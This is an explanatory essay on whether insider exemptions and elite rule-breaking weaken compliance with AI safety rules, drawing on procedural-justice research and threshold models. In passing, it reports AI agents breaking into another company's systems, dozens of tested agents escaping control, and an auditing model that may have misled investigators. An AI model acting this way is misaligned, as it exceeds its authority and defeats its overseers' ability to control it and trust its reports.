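# Insider exemptions, rule-breaking by elites, and compliance with AI safety rules

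## What are insider exemptions and elite violations, and why does AI safety depend on willing compliance?

An elite violation is a breach of a rule by someone who makes, enforces or publicly champions it. Dominic Cummings, then senior aide to the British prime minister, committed one in 2020 when he travelled 420 km to a family estate during a lockdown his own government had imposed. An insider exemption frees a party close to those who make or enforce a rule from having to follow it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains one in *Article 2*, which exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

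Cummings broke a rule that applied to him, whereas a defence ministry that fields an untested AI system does not violate the Act, because the governments that adopted it exempted their own armed forces. People who do have to obey may still conclude from both cases that those in power think rules are for others, and may then comply less.

Seeing a powerful person break a rule may make others careless about following it, but this is a hypothesis. It could also leave their conduct unchanged, or anger them into following the rule more closely. Compliance here means doing what a rule requires, which is different from trusting the government or telling a survey that one intends to obey. The hypothesis matters for AI because safety rules for the most capable models depend heavily on the honesty and effort of the companies that have to follow them.

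### Four ways to escape a rule

Anyone can read a written exemption, like the EU's military exclusion, and its opponents can argue against it before the law passes. A written limit is an insider exemption only if the party it spares has close ties to the rule-makers, and many limits spare no such party. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, places its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The start-ups below that threshold have no special influence over the legislature.

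With a discretionary waiver, the rule covers everyone on paper, but an official decides not to apply it to a particular party. AI policy has no clear example yet. The closest is from June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before making them available again (Fortune, 2026). Officials imposed and lifted a restriction rather than waiving a rule, but as with a waiver, much depended on their judgment of one company. In August the White House also declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate new models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Companies that cannot read the standard cannot tell whether officials have relaxed it for a competitor.

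The other two cases are punished and unpunished violations. Other senior figures in Britain also broke lockdown rules, but Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright point out in *The Cummings effect* (2020) that when newspapers exposed Cummings's trip in May 2020, his was the first case not immediately followed by an apology and a resignation. His violation went unpunished, while the officials who resigned were punished, if loss of office counts as punishment. Both kinds of violation show the public that an insider broke the rule, but only a punished one also shows that the rule is enforced against insiders, so evidence about one kind may reveal little about the other.

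It can take a long time to know which kind a case is. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an incident in July. The company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Until the case ends, nobody can say whether OpenAI broke the law or, if it did, whether it will escape punishment.

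### Why appearances count as well as law

In each of these cases, the law determines whether the rule binds a party. But people act on what they believe about the rule, and few of them have read it. Legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to set rules and ought to be obeyed, connects what people believe to how they act. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a matter of how the people under an authority see it. They can regard the power of an AI system or a regulator as unjustified even when the system performs well and the regulator acts lawfully. He argues that voluntary compliance and cooperation depend on people seeing that power as justified, which good performance does not guarantee.

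People may believe that the law exempts someone it still binds, or that someone broke a law that did not apply. The AI Act's national security exclusion reads like a blanket exemption, but an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that other applicable laws may limit its effect, as may the difficulty of distinguishing national security from public security. A company that takes the exclusion at face value will overestimate how far governments have exempted themselves. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and the state's lawsuit relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Newspaper readers could easily conclude that a developer broke the AI safety law and got away with it. If perceptions drive compliance, that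 impression could weaken it even though it is legally wrong.

### What the rules ask, and what an outsider can check

CSIS compared the rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and found that nearly every set has the same core requirements. Developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities, take steps against the risks they find, and publish a safety framework that states which risks they test for and how they will respond to them. Most rules also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Many require incident reports as well. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

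Lawmakers have disagreed about whether to require outside audits. Legislators in California and New York removed the requirement from their bills, while Illinois kept it. At the federal level, audits depend on companies keeping their promises. Six US companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026 and have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

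These duties differ a good deal in how far anyone outside the company can confirm that it has met them.

| Duty | What an outsider can see | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published text, sometimes with redactions | Whether staff follow it |
| Risk tests | Published results, and how a released model behaves | How hard the testers tried, and anything about unreleased models |
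| Incident reports | Incidents that reach a victim outside the company | Incidents that stay inside |
| Audits | The auditor's name and whatever the company publishes | What the auditor got to see, and when |
| Security | Thefts and breaches that become public | Everyday protection of the weights |

A developer's use of models it has not released is the hardest part to check. Companies run such models on their own code and research, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules deal with this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The summary does not include the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check it. Both laws also refer to using a model "extensively"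 inside the company without defining the word, and both let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the developer classed each small change as immaterial, it has not had to disclose any of them.

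Incident reports have a similar weakness, because officials may have to rely on companies for the information. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents under test had escaped its control, but had made only 27 of them public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Both numbers came from OpenAI. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a corporate blog post (Gao, 2026, in Chinese, for the business outlet Yicai).

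Audits should close some of this gap, and may eventually do so. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that auditing standards are still immature and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The Next Web (2026) described the only large example so far. The company under review paid for the review and supplied the AI model that the investigators used as a tool, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

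### What penalties cannot buy

A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer saves €100 million by testing carelessly and the regulator has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed €2 billion to make carelessness unprofitable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market. Three per cent reaches €2 billion only at a turnover of about €67 billion. Blocking a model from the market is a heavier threat, but the Commission still has to discover the breach first. The sums are smaller in the United States, where California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along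 with any profits from the practices it objects to.

Higher fines would help with plain breaches but do much less to make testers thorough. Testers checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can spend an afternoon or three months on it, and in both cases they may truthfully report that they found nothing. The afternoon's work brings no fine because it complies on paper. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, makes the general point that a provider may satisfy the letter of a statute by attesting to its own conduct, while the underlying claim remains difficult for an independent verifier to check.

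Penalties may also discourage candour. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own dealings with investigators and now appears in the complaint against the company. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to volunteer less. But withholding information can also hurt a company. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the same complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. And *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that even reports nobody can confirm at the time leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false.

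California's lawmakers knowingly accepted this dependence. Under SB 53, companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this arrangement as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the law risks being useful only in fairly egregious cases.

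AI safety does not have to depend on willing compliance forever. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. A regulator with that kind of access to an AI company would depend far less on the company's goodwill, but regulators do not have it today. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU AI Office's first formal requests to developers under those powers, on 24 August 2026, were for information.

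### Whose compliance is at stake

Rival developers come first because they carry most of the duties. A company that spends months on testing falls behind one that does not, so it may well be willing to follow the rule only as long as enough competitors do.

Governments both write AI rules and are subject to them. They decide whether to enforce the law against a national champion and whether to keep an agreement with other states, and they run their own military systems.

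A developer's staff determine how well it complies in practice. They choose how hard to test, write the quarterly summaries, and notice when a manager overrules the safety framework. They are also best placed to tell a regulator, but the law protects only some of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53, after late amendments, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than critics wanted. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

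The public has few duties of this kind. The AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the obligations it places on other users. For most people, compliance means following a provider's terms of use or, at work, labelling a deepfake. Public support also affects whether safety laws survive, but withdrawing that support is not a form of non-compliance.

### Evidence about citizens, duties on companies

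Most of the behavioural evidence on elite violations concerns the group with the fewest duties. Fancourt and colleagues analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in Britain. Six companies signed the White House Accord, which is too few for a survey sample, and CSIS counts only a handful of firms anywhere with the computing power, expertise and money to keep working at the frontier.

The difference in kind is probably more serious than the difference in number. A citizen who hears of an official's lockdown trip may feel anger or shame and act on it the same afternoon. A company acts through lawyers, boards and budgets, and deals with the same regulator for years. It may keep complying out of fear for its reputation long after its executives have stopped respecting the rule. It may also use a competitor's exemption as a reason to stop, without any feeling about fairness. States also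 have security interests that households don't. Citizen studies therefore apply best to the public and, with some caution, to employees, who make personal choices inside an organisation. For rival developers and governments, the better guide is how firms and states have behaved under unequal rules in other fields, though it is uncertain whether those fields resemble AI.

Non-compliance could also spread differently in a small group. When one person ignores a lockdown, few of the people complying will notice. If one of six companies openly abandons its commitments, the other five will know, but they may never find out if it does so only inside its own laboratories.

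## Do people obey rules because they think the authority is fair?

An insider exemption might weaken other people's compliance, and the usual explanation is that it makes the authority look unfair. The American psychologist Tom Tyler set out the theory behind this in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, dispute much of the research that followed. They describe its founding premise as being that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate break fewer laws, because they feel they ought to obey whether or not anyone would punish them. If Tyler is right, legitimacy should matter most for rules that are hard to police, as many AI safety rules are.

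### Tyler's theory, and what an exemption does to it

In theory, fair procedures make people see an authority as legitimate, and people who see it as legitimate obey it more. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, list the four elements that researchers usually look for in a fair procedure: citizens can take part (often called voice), the authority decides neutrally, it conveys trustworthy motives, and it treats people with dignity and respect.

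A police officer who stops a driver for speeding might let her explain herself, ticket every car above the same speed, mention that a child was hurt on this road last month, and be polite throughout. None of this lowers the fine, but Tyler would expect the driver to resent it less, think better of the police, and keep to the limit next week when the road is empty.

Psychologists have given two explanations for why procedure should matter when the fine stays the same. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in the 1970s that people want a fair hearing because it gives them some control over the result. Allan Lind and Tyler argued in 1988 that people also read their treatment as a sign of their standing in the group that the authority represents. If people care about results, an exemption should bother mainly those who lose by it, such as a company whose exempt competitor gets to market sooner.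 If they care about standing, it could offend people who lose nothing, because they would take it as a sign that somebody else ranks higher.

Of the four elements, neutrality is the one an insider exemption most directly violates. A neutral authority decides on the facts and applies its rules consistently, and exempting a well-connected party looks like the opposite. But an exemption can seem neutral if the exempt party differs from others in a way that matters to the rule. This is why few drivers think the police are biased when ambulances are allowed to break the speed limit. People will disagree about whether a defence ministry or a favoured developer is different in this way.

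People may also suspect the authority's motives. A company that has to comply with the EU's AI Act may wonder whether governments that exempted their own armed forces believe the rules are necessary. Violations by elites raise this doubt even more strongly. An official who tells people to stay at home and then drives across the country seems not to have taken the danger seriously. Punishing the official shows that enforcement is neutral, but does little to show that the people who made the rule believed in it.

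A written exemption may leave voice and respect intact, because people can debate it openly beforehand and the regulator can be courteous to the companies it still regulates. A secret waiver denies people a voice, since they cannot object to a decision they have not heard about. The theory therefore predicts that a secret waiver does more damage than an exemption published with reasons, even if both release the same party from the same duty.

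Most surveys cannot test such predictions because they combine answers about neutrality, voice and respect into one score. An experiment within the New Hampshire Youth Study, a long-running survey of American adolescents, separated two of these elements. Almost 400 participants read a story in which a police officer refuses a young person's request for a permit. The researchers varied whether the officer listened and whether he was impartial. Impartiality and listening each raised participants' ratings of the officer's fairness and legitimacy. This directly supports the idea that neutrality matters in its own right, although participants were judging a fictional officer and the experiment measured their ratings rather than their conduct.

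Abiri describes a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which found that the bare forms of legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even policies as controversial as online censorship seem more legitimate. Signs of neutrality, respectful treatment and a chance to be heard had a larger effect. Abiri thinks that public, stable and consistently applied rules signal that power is not arbitrary, but warns that the signal backfires once people see the rules as theatre. An exemption for insiders could plausibly have that effect, though Abiri offers no data on it.

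### How strong are the links?

Walters and Bolger carried out the main meta-analysis of whether any of this affects obedience to the law. They pooled 64 studies published or completed between 1990 and early 2018, which contained 95 samples, 112,313 people and 196 effect sizes. Some of the studies measured compliance by behaviour, such as past offending or arrests, and others by what people said they intended to do. The results did not differ significantly between the two types of measure.

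The table gives correlations and path coefficients. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A path coefficient is similar, but it isolates one link by holding the third variable constant. For example, the path from procedural justice to compliance measures whatever connection remains among people who see the authority as equally legitimate. Longitudinal studies measured the same people at different times.

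| Link | Correlation, all studies | Correlation, longitudinal | Path, all studies | Path, longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

People who think an authority is fair also tend to think it legitimate. This link is fairly strong, but the link between legitimacy and compliance is much weaker. Fairness and legitimacy share about 22% of their variation, as measured by the squared correlation, while legitimacy and compliance share only 2%.

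In the longitudinal studies, the direct path from procedural justice to compliance disappears because the indirect effect through legitimacy accounts for the whole correlation. The indirect effect is the path from procedural justice to legitimacy multiplied by the path from legitimacy to compliance. Across all studies, it is about 0.05, and the direct path adds another 0.05, for an overall correlation of 0.10. In the longitudinal studies, the indirect effect is about 0.07, slightly more than the overall correlation of 0.06.

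Walters and Bolger attribute this to how long the two attitudes last. A judgment about fair treatment belongs to a particular situation, while a belief in legitimacy is more stable and so can still influence behaviour a year or two later. Another explanation is that surveys taken at one sitting exaggerate the direct link, because someone who wants to appear a good citizen may both praise the police and deny ever breaking the law. The timing of the surveys could also have biased the result. One study of Australian tax offenders measured compliance six years after asking about fairness but only four years after asking about legitimacy.

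The longitudinal evidence is also limited. Only 12 samples were longitudinal, and only five of those measured all three variables. The seven that linked legitimacy to later compliance consisted of prisoners, young offenders, probationers, tax offenders and schoolchildren. These groups have little in common with the managers of an AI company. Younger samples also showed a stronger link in general, which may partly explain why the longitudinal figure is higher.

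Taken at face value, the longitudinal figures imply that a fall of one standard deviation in perceived fairness would reduce compliance by about 0.07 of a standard deviation. A fall in perceived fairness that large would take an average person below about five-sixths of the population. A tax authority with millions of taxpayers might notice the resulting drop in compliance, but no researcher could detect it among a handful of AI developers.

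The averages also hide a lot of variation. In the national samples from the 2010 European Social Survey, the correlation between the legitimacy of the police and obeying the law was 0.17 in Ireland and Spain, 0.08 in the United Kingdom, and almost zero in Ukraine and Bulgaria.

A later, larger meta-analysis of 123 policing studies, with 200,966 participants, examined why fairness and legitimacy go together. Legitimacy correlated at 0.41 with procedural justice and at 0.39 with social identity, meaning how far people identify with the police or with the community the police represent. When the researchers considered both at once, each had a separate effect of nearly 0.3. Fair treatment also seemed to increase legitimacy partly by strengthening people's identification with the group, as Lind and Tyler's emphasis on standing would suggest, but this indirect effect was small (0.08) and came from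 19 samples, most of them British or Australian.

That result suggests that people who see the authority as "one of us" may forgive it a good deal, whereas those who already feel like outsiders have less reason to. However, the researchers analysed only legitimacy, not compliance. A more recent meta-analysis extends the subject from police and courts to the political system, which is closer to the lawmakers and regulators who write AI rules, but it also covers attitudes rather than compliance. Walters and Bolger's figures therefore remain the best available estimate of the link between legitimacy and compliance.

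### Does fairness cause obedience?

Critics have doubted for more than thirty years that these correlations show cause and effect. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1999) traces the dispute to research on unpopular rulings of the US Supreme Court. James Gibson argued in 1989 that perceptions of fair procedure did not influence compliance with such rulings. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied in 1991 that these perceptions influenced compliance indirectly, through legitimacy. Gibson answered that Tyler and Rasinski might have the causation wrong, but neither side had conclusive evidence.

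Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep renewed the challenge in an exchange with Tyler in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science (2017). They accepted that people who feel fairly treated see the police as more legitimate and, with few exceptions, obey the law more. But they argued that no one had shown that changing how the police behave changes either people's beliefs or their conduct. Most of the studies measured all the attitudes in one survey, so the influence could run the other way. For example, people who often break the law may decide that the police are unfair in order to feel better about it. A third factor, such as upbringing, may also shape both how people see the police and whether they obey the law.

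There is some evidence for the reverse direction. In a longitudinal study of 1,142 young male offenders, belief in the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19. The New Hampshire researchers looked for the same pattern by comparing participants' reactions in their experiment with surveys the participants had completed up to 31 months earlier. Earlier belief in the legitimacy of the police did not predict how fair participants thought the fictional officer was, which favours Tyler. But it did predict whether they saw him as legitimate, and in two of the three earlier surveys, participants who reported more delinquency later rated him as less fair.

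One way to test this is to change how the police behave and measure the effects. Mazerolle and colleagues pooled studies of police programmes that used at least one element of procedural justice in dealing with the public. Satisfaction, confidence and perceived fairness all improved significantly, as did compliance and cooperation. Legitimacy also improved, but the change was not statistically significant.

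This result is awkward for the theory because if compliance rises while legitimacy hardly changes, legitimacy may not be what connects fairness to obedience. Walters and Bolger found nearly the reverse in the longitudinal studies. The two findings may still be compatible. Mazerolle and colleagues note that legitimacy is complicated to measure, so the programmes may have changed it in ways the surveys missed. Their analysis also combined compliance with cooperation, and helping an officer during a conversation is much easier than obeying the law for the next year.

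Nagin and Telep's deeper objection, in their 2020 article, is that beliefs about fairness and legitimacy come from a lifetime of history, culture, community and family, so one or two encounters with the police are unlikely to change them. They acknowledge some encouraging newer evidence, for example that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves what citizens think of the police. They still see no proof that fair treatment reduces crime, though they value it for its own sake. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* similarly concludes that three decades of research have convincingly tied perceived fairness to legitimacy but have produced little evidence that deliberate reform substantially improves public cooperation.

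Tyler conceded in the 2017 exchange that there was little research of this kind on policing itself. He argued that social psychology and management research, where experiments are more common, makes it plausible that fairer practices would work in policing too, and that police forces could reasonably act on this without waiting for definitive trials. Nagin and Telep welcomed the concession and said the remaining disagreement was mainly about how frankly to tell policymakers that the evidence is weak.

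The evidence so far favours Nagin and Telep's position on causation. Tyler may still be right about reform, since treating people fairly takes few resources and has other benefits. But the claim that an exemption will reduce compliance depends on a causal link, and specifically on unfairness reducing compliance, whereas the police programmes tested only improvements in fairness.

If people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, a single scandal should barely change what they think of a force they have known since childhood. But companies have dealt with the EU's AI Office for only a short time and have few settled beliefs about it, so an early exemption or an unpunished breach might influence them more. This is conjecture, because the research on policing offers little evidence about how people form opinions of new regulators.

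### Other reasons to obey

People also obey because they fear punishment or because they agree with the rule. Legitimacy makes a difference only when someone disagrees with a rule, could safely break it, and follows it anyway out of respect for whoever made it.

People often obey rules because they agree with them. Nagin and Telep point out that prohibitions on predatory crime have a legitimacy of their own that has lasted across time and place. Few people refrain from robbery because the police have treated them well. By the same reasoning, a developer that thinks it reckless to release a model without testing whether it can help with biological weapons will run the tests even if it despises the regulator. An exemption for a rival is more likely to weaken the developer's commitment to duties it thinks pointless, such as writing a quarterly summary that it suspects nobody reads.

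Deterrence is harder to separate from legitimacy, because an unpunished violation affects both. When an official breaks a rule and keeps his job, the public may conclude that the rule-makers are hypocrites or that the rule is not strictly enforced. Either belief could reduce compliance, but more inspections would help with the second and might do nothing for the first. A written exemption makes deterrence and legitimacy easier to separate, because it leaves the penalties for everyone else unchanged. If compliance falls after an exemption, reduced fear of punishment is probably not the reason. However, people may also be reacting to fewer others having to comply, a separate mechanism called conditional compliance, and companies may have commercial reasons for complying less.

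Being seen as legitimate is also different from deserving to be obeyed. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that those who govern must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out for themselves that the power over them is legitimate. A secret waiver would fail this requirement even if the official had excellent reasons for granting it. The waiver might not reduce compliance while it stayed secret, since people can't resent an exemption they don't know about, but compliance could drop suddenly if a newspaper found out.

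### What research on AI regulation adds

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, but so far they have measured either what people think of the rules or what organisations do about them.

In the largest of the opinion studies, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulation, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Respondents also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but each of these preferences was about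 a quarter as large and varied by country. Brazilians, for example, slightly preferred to let companies write the rules.

Respondents also answered separate questions about AI in warfare, the use for which the EU's law makes its broadest exception. They put safety ahead of innovation there too, and they preferred international rules more strongly than they did for policing or the workplace. So the public does not seem to think military AI should be left unregulated. But none of the hypothetical proposals contained an exemption, so the results don't show how much respondents would have minded one.

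Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches public preferences, and cite Tyler's book among others in support. The book does not quite support this, because Tyler's theory is about obeying an authority even when one dislikes its rules, while Lundgren and Tallberg's claim is about rules people agree with. Their survey also measured choices and ratings, not compliance, and most of the respondents will never have to comply with a rule for AI developers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust in government and in AI companies predicts support for slowing AI development or banning certain systems, so it does not measure compliance either.

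Some authors assess legitimacy themselves instead of asking people whether they consider the rules legitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of the leading developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" because no democratic body authorised them and the companies alone define the risks, choose the tests and revise the promises. This is a reasoned judgment about whether the commitments deserve respect, but it does not show whether the companies' own staff agree.

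Other studies look at conduct. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had not published the safety framework they promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. Even combined with the "failing" grade, this doesn't show that companies ignore illegitimate rules. The other twelve companies made the same promise under the same arrangements, so the way the commitments came about cannot explain the difference. A difference in how each company viewed the commitments could explain it, but nobody recorded those views.

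Evidence about the AI Act is less complete. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act and found few. Developers who mentioned it mostly claimed to comply or passed responsibility to whoever used the model next. Some said the Act did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose. They may well be right, but their statements show developers deciding for themselves that a rule does not apply to them. The mentions do not show whether developers who claim to comply actually do, or what any of them think of the regulator.

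*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) comes closest to covering both beliefs and conduct, but its survey had only 15 respondents. They considered the Act highly important, yet most of their organisations were still at an early stage of preparing for it, and 47% reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and the EU's data protection law. Respondents may think a law important without thinking it legitimate, and they were reporting their own readiness.

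None of these works measures perceived legitimacy and compliance in the same organisations. Researchers could do so by asking safety staff at several developers how fair they think the regulator is, then comparing the answers with what auditors find a year later. The auditors that companies are to hire under the White House Accord could provide those findings, if the companies share the results.

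## How can one party's non-compliance spread to others?

Suppose a government exempts one AI developer from testing its models for dangerous capabilities, because the company supplies the armed forces. A rival that still has to run the tests might start to neglect them for any of four reasons.

One way non-compliance can spread is through reciprocity. A company that follows a safety rule may resent another company's exemption and ask why it should bother to comply. This could happen even if the two companies' products don't compete.

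The exemption also gives competitors information about the danger. Officials have seen confidential test results, so if they let a company skip the tests, its competitors may infer that the danger is smaller than officials say. But if the exempt company's model causes an accident, its competitors learn that the tests were worth running.

Non-compliance may also change norms. Engineers who see a respected company release untested models may come to regard testing as optional, regardless of how dangerous they think the models are.

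Non-compliance can also spread through competition. If an exempt company gets its model to market two months sooner and takes customers, a rival may cut its own testing because it is losing money, even if it respects the regulator and believes the danger is real.

The right remedy depends on which of these is at work. Publishing the evidence behind a rule might settle doubts about the danger, but it would not bring back lost customers. A breach that stays secret causes no resentment, but it can still take business from competitors. We can learn almost nothing about competitive cost from studies of citizens, because an official who breaks a lockdown takes no customers from anyone.

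### Contingent consent

Political scientist Margaret Levi has studied why people pay taxes and volunteer for wars when each of them would be better off leaving it to others. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. "Contingent consent" is the equivalent for things a government can only ask for, such as enlisting. In AI policy, following California's SB 53 out of respect for the state would be quasi-voluntary compliance, while keeping the promises in the White House Accord would be closer to contingent consent.

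In both cases people's willingness depends on how the government behaves and on what other people do. French-speaking Canadians resisted service in the world wars partly because they thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education. Levi (1997) argues in *The Contingencies of Consent* that otherwise willing citizens become less willing when they discover that some people are not contributing.

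Her closest example to an insider exemption comes from Australia in the 1960s and 1970s. In the Berggruen Institute interview *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she recalls that a senior judge who had once been a tax lawyer began to create loopholes for well-off people. Everyone else then revolted against paying, and the government had to rebuild the system to make it fairer and ensure that everyone paid. "No one wants to be a sucker," she says. The story fits the theory well, but she gives no figures, and ordinary taxpayers may also have been copying a way of avoiding tax that they had seen work.

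Levi does not think people always need to see others comply. She describes three cases:

- Someone who thinks the government untrustworthy and illegitimate complies only under coercion.
- Someone who thinks it trustworthy complies if the government will make free-riders comply too.
- Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate complies without any such assurance.

An exemption would therefore do the most harm in the middle case, where people think the regulator is competent and honest but feel no deeper duty to obey it. That may well describe how AI companies see a new regulator. In the last case an exemption should do no harm, unless it weakens the regulator's legitimacy and so moves people into the middle case. Levi admits that testing these conditions directly would be overwhelmingly difficult. When she, Tom Tyler and Audrey Sacks examined survey data from Africa, they could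 measure people's willingness to pay tax but not whether they paid.

### When does a single developer stop complying?

A simple condition brings these influences together. A developer complies as long as

pF + dL ≥ c + k(1 − s)

The left side contains the reasons to comply. The expected penalty, pF, is the chance of getting caught (p) multiplied by the fine (F). The felt duty, dL, is the developer's sense of obligation (d) multiplied by the regulator's legitimacy (L). The right side contains the costs of complying. The work costs c, k is what the developer would lose to its rivals if it complied and none of them did, and s is the share of rivals that comply. An exempt rival that skips the work counts as not complying.

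Suppose, for illustration, that pF = 3, dL = 5, c = 4 and k = 10, and that the developer has five rivals. Its reasons to comply, pF + dL, add up to 8. If the exemptions also damage the regulator's legitimacy and dL falls to 3, the total drops to 6.

| Exempt rivals | Cost of complying | Complies if dL = 5? | Complies if dL = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes, just |
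| 2 | 8 | Yes, just | No |
| 3 | 10 | No | No |

The developer keeps complying after as many as two exemptions if its respect for the regulator is intact, but after only one if that respect has weakened. Exemptions can thus both make compliance more expensive and weaken the sense of duty that made the expense tolerable.

The term k(1 − s) in the condition represents competitive cost. Resentment, doubts about the danger and a weaker norm would reduce the felt duty. An unpunished violation might also reduce p, which may fall further as more companies break the rule, because a small enforcement team can investigate only a limited number at once.

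The condition treats felt duty, d, as independent of what rivals do, except in the example, which lowers it by assumption. A citizen has no competitors, so k is zero and the condition implies that other people's behaviour makes no difference. If experiments show that people copy rule-breakers even when nobody competes, d must depend on s, and the condition understates how easily non-compliance spreads.

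### Thresholds and cascades

One developer's decision changes the situation for the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how decisions that depend on what others do add up. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before that person does, which is the point where the benefits begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

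In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for how many others must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds differ by only one person.

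If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will be rioting at the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r.

For safety rules, a developer's threshold is the number of others that must comply before it will. The developer in the example above needs three of its five rivals to comply, or four if its felt duty drops to 3. In another hypothetical example, six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All six comply at first, because each sees the other five complying. Then the government exempts the developer with threshold 0, the only one that would have complied whatever the others did, and that developer stops testing.

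| Thresholds of those still complying | Others each one sees complying | Who stops next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | The developer that needs 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | The developer that needs 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer that needs 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | The developer that needs 2 |
| 1 | 0 | The developer that needs 1 |

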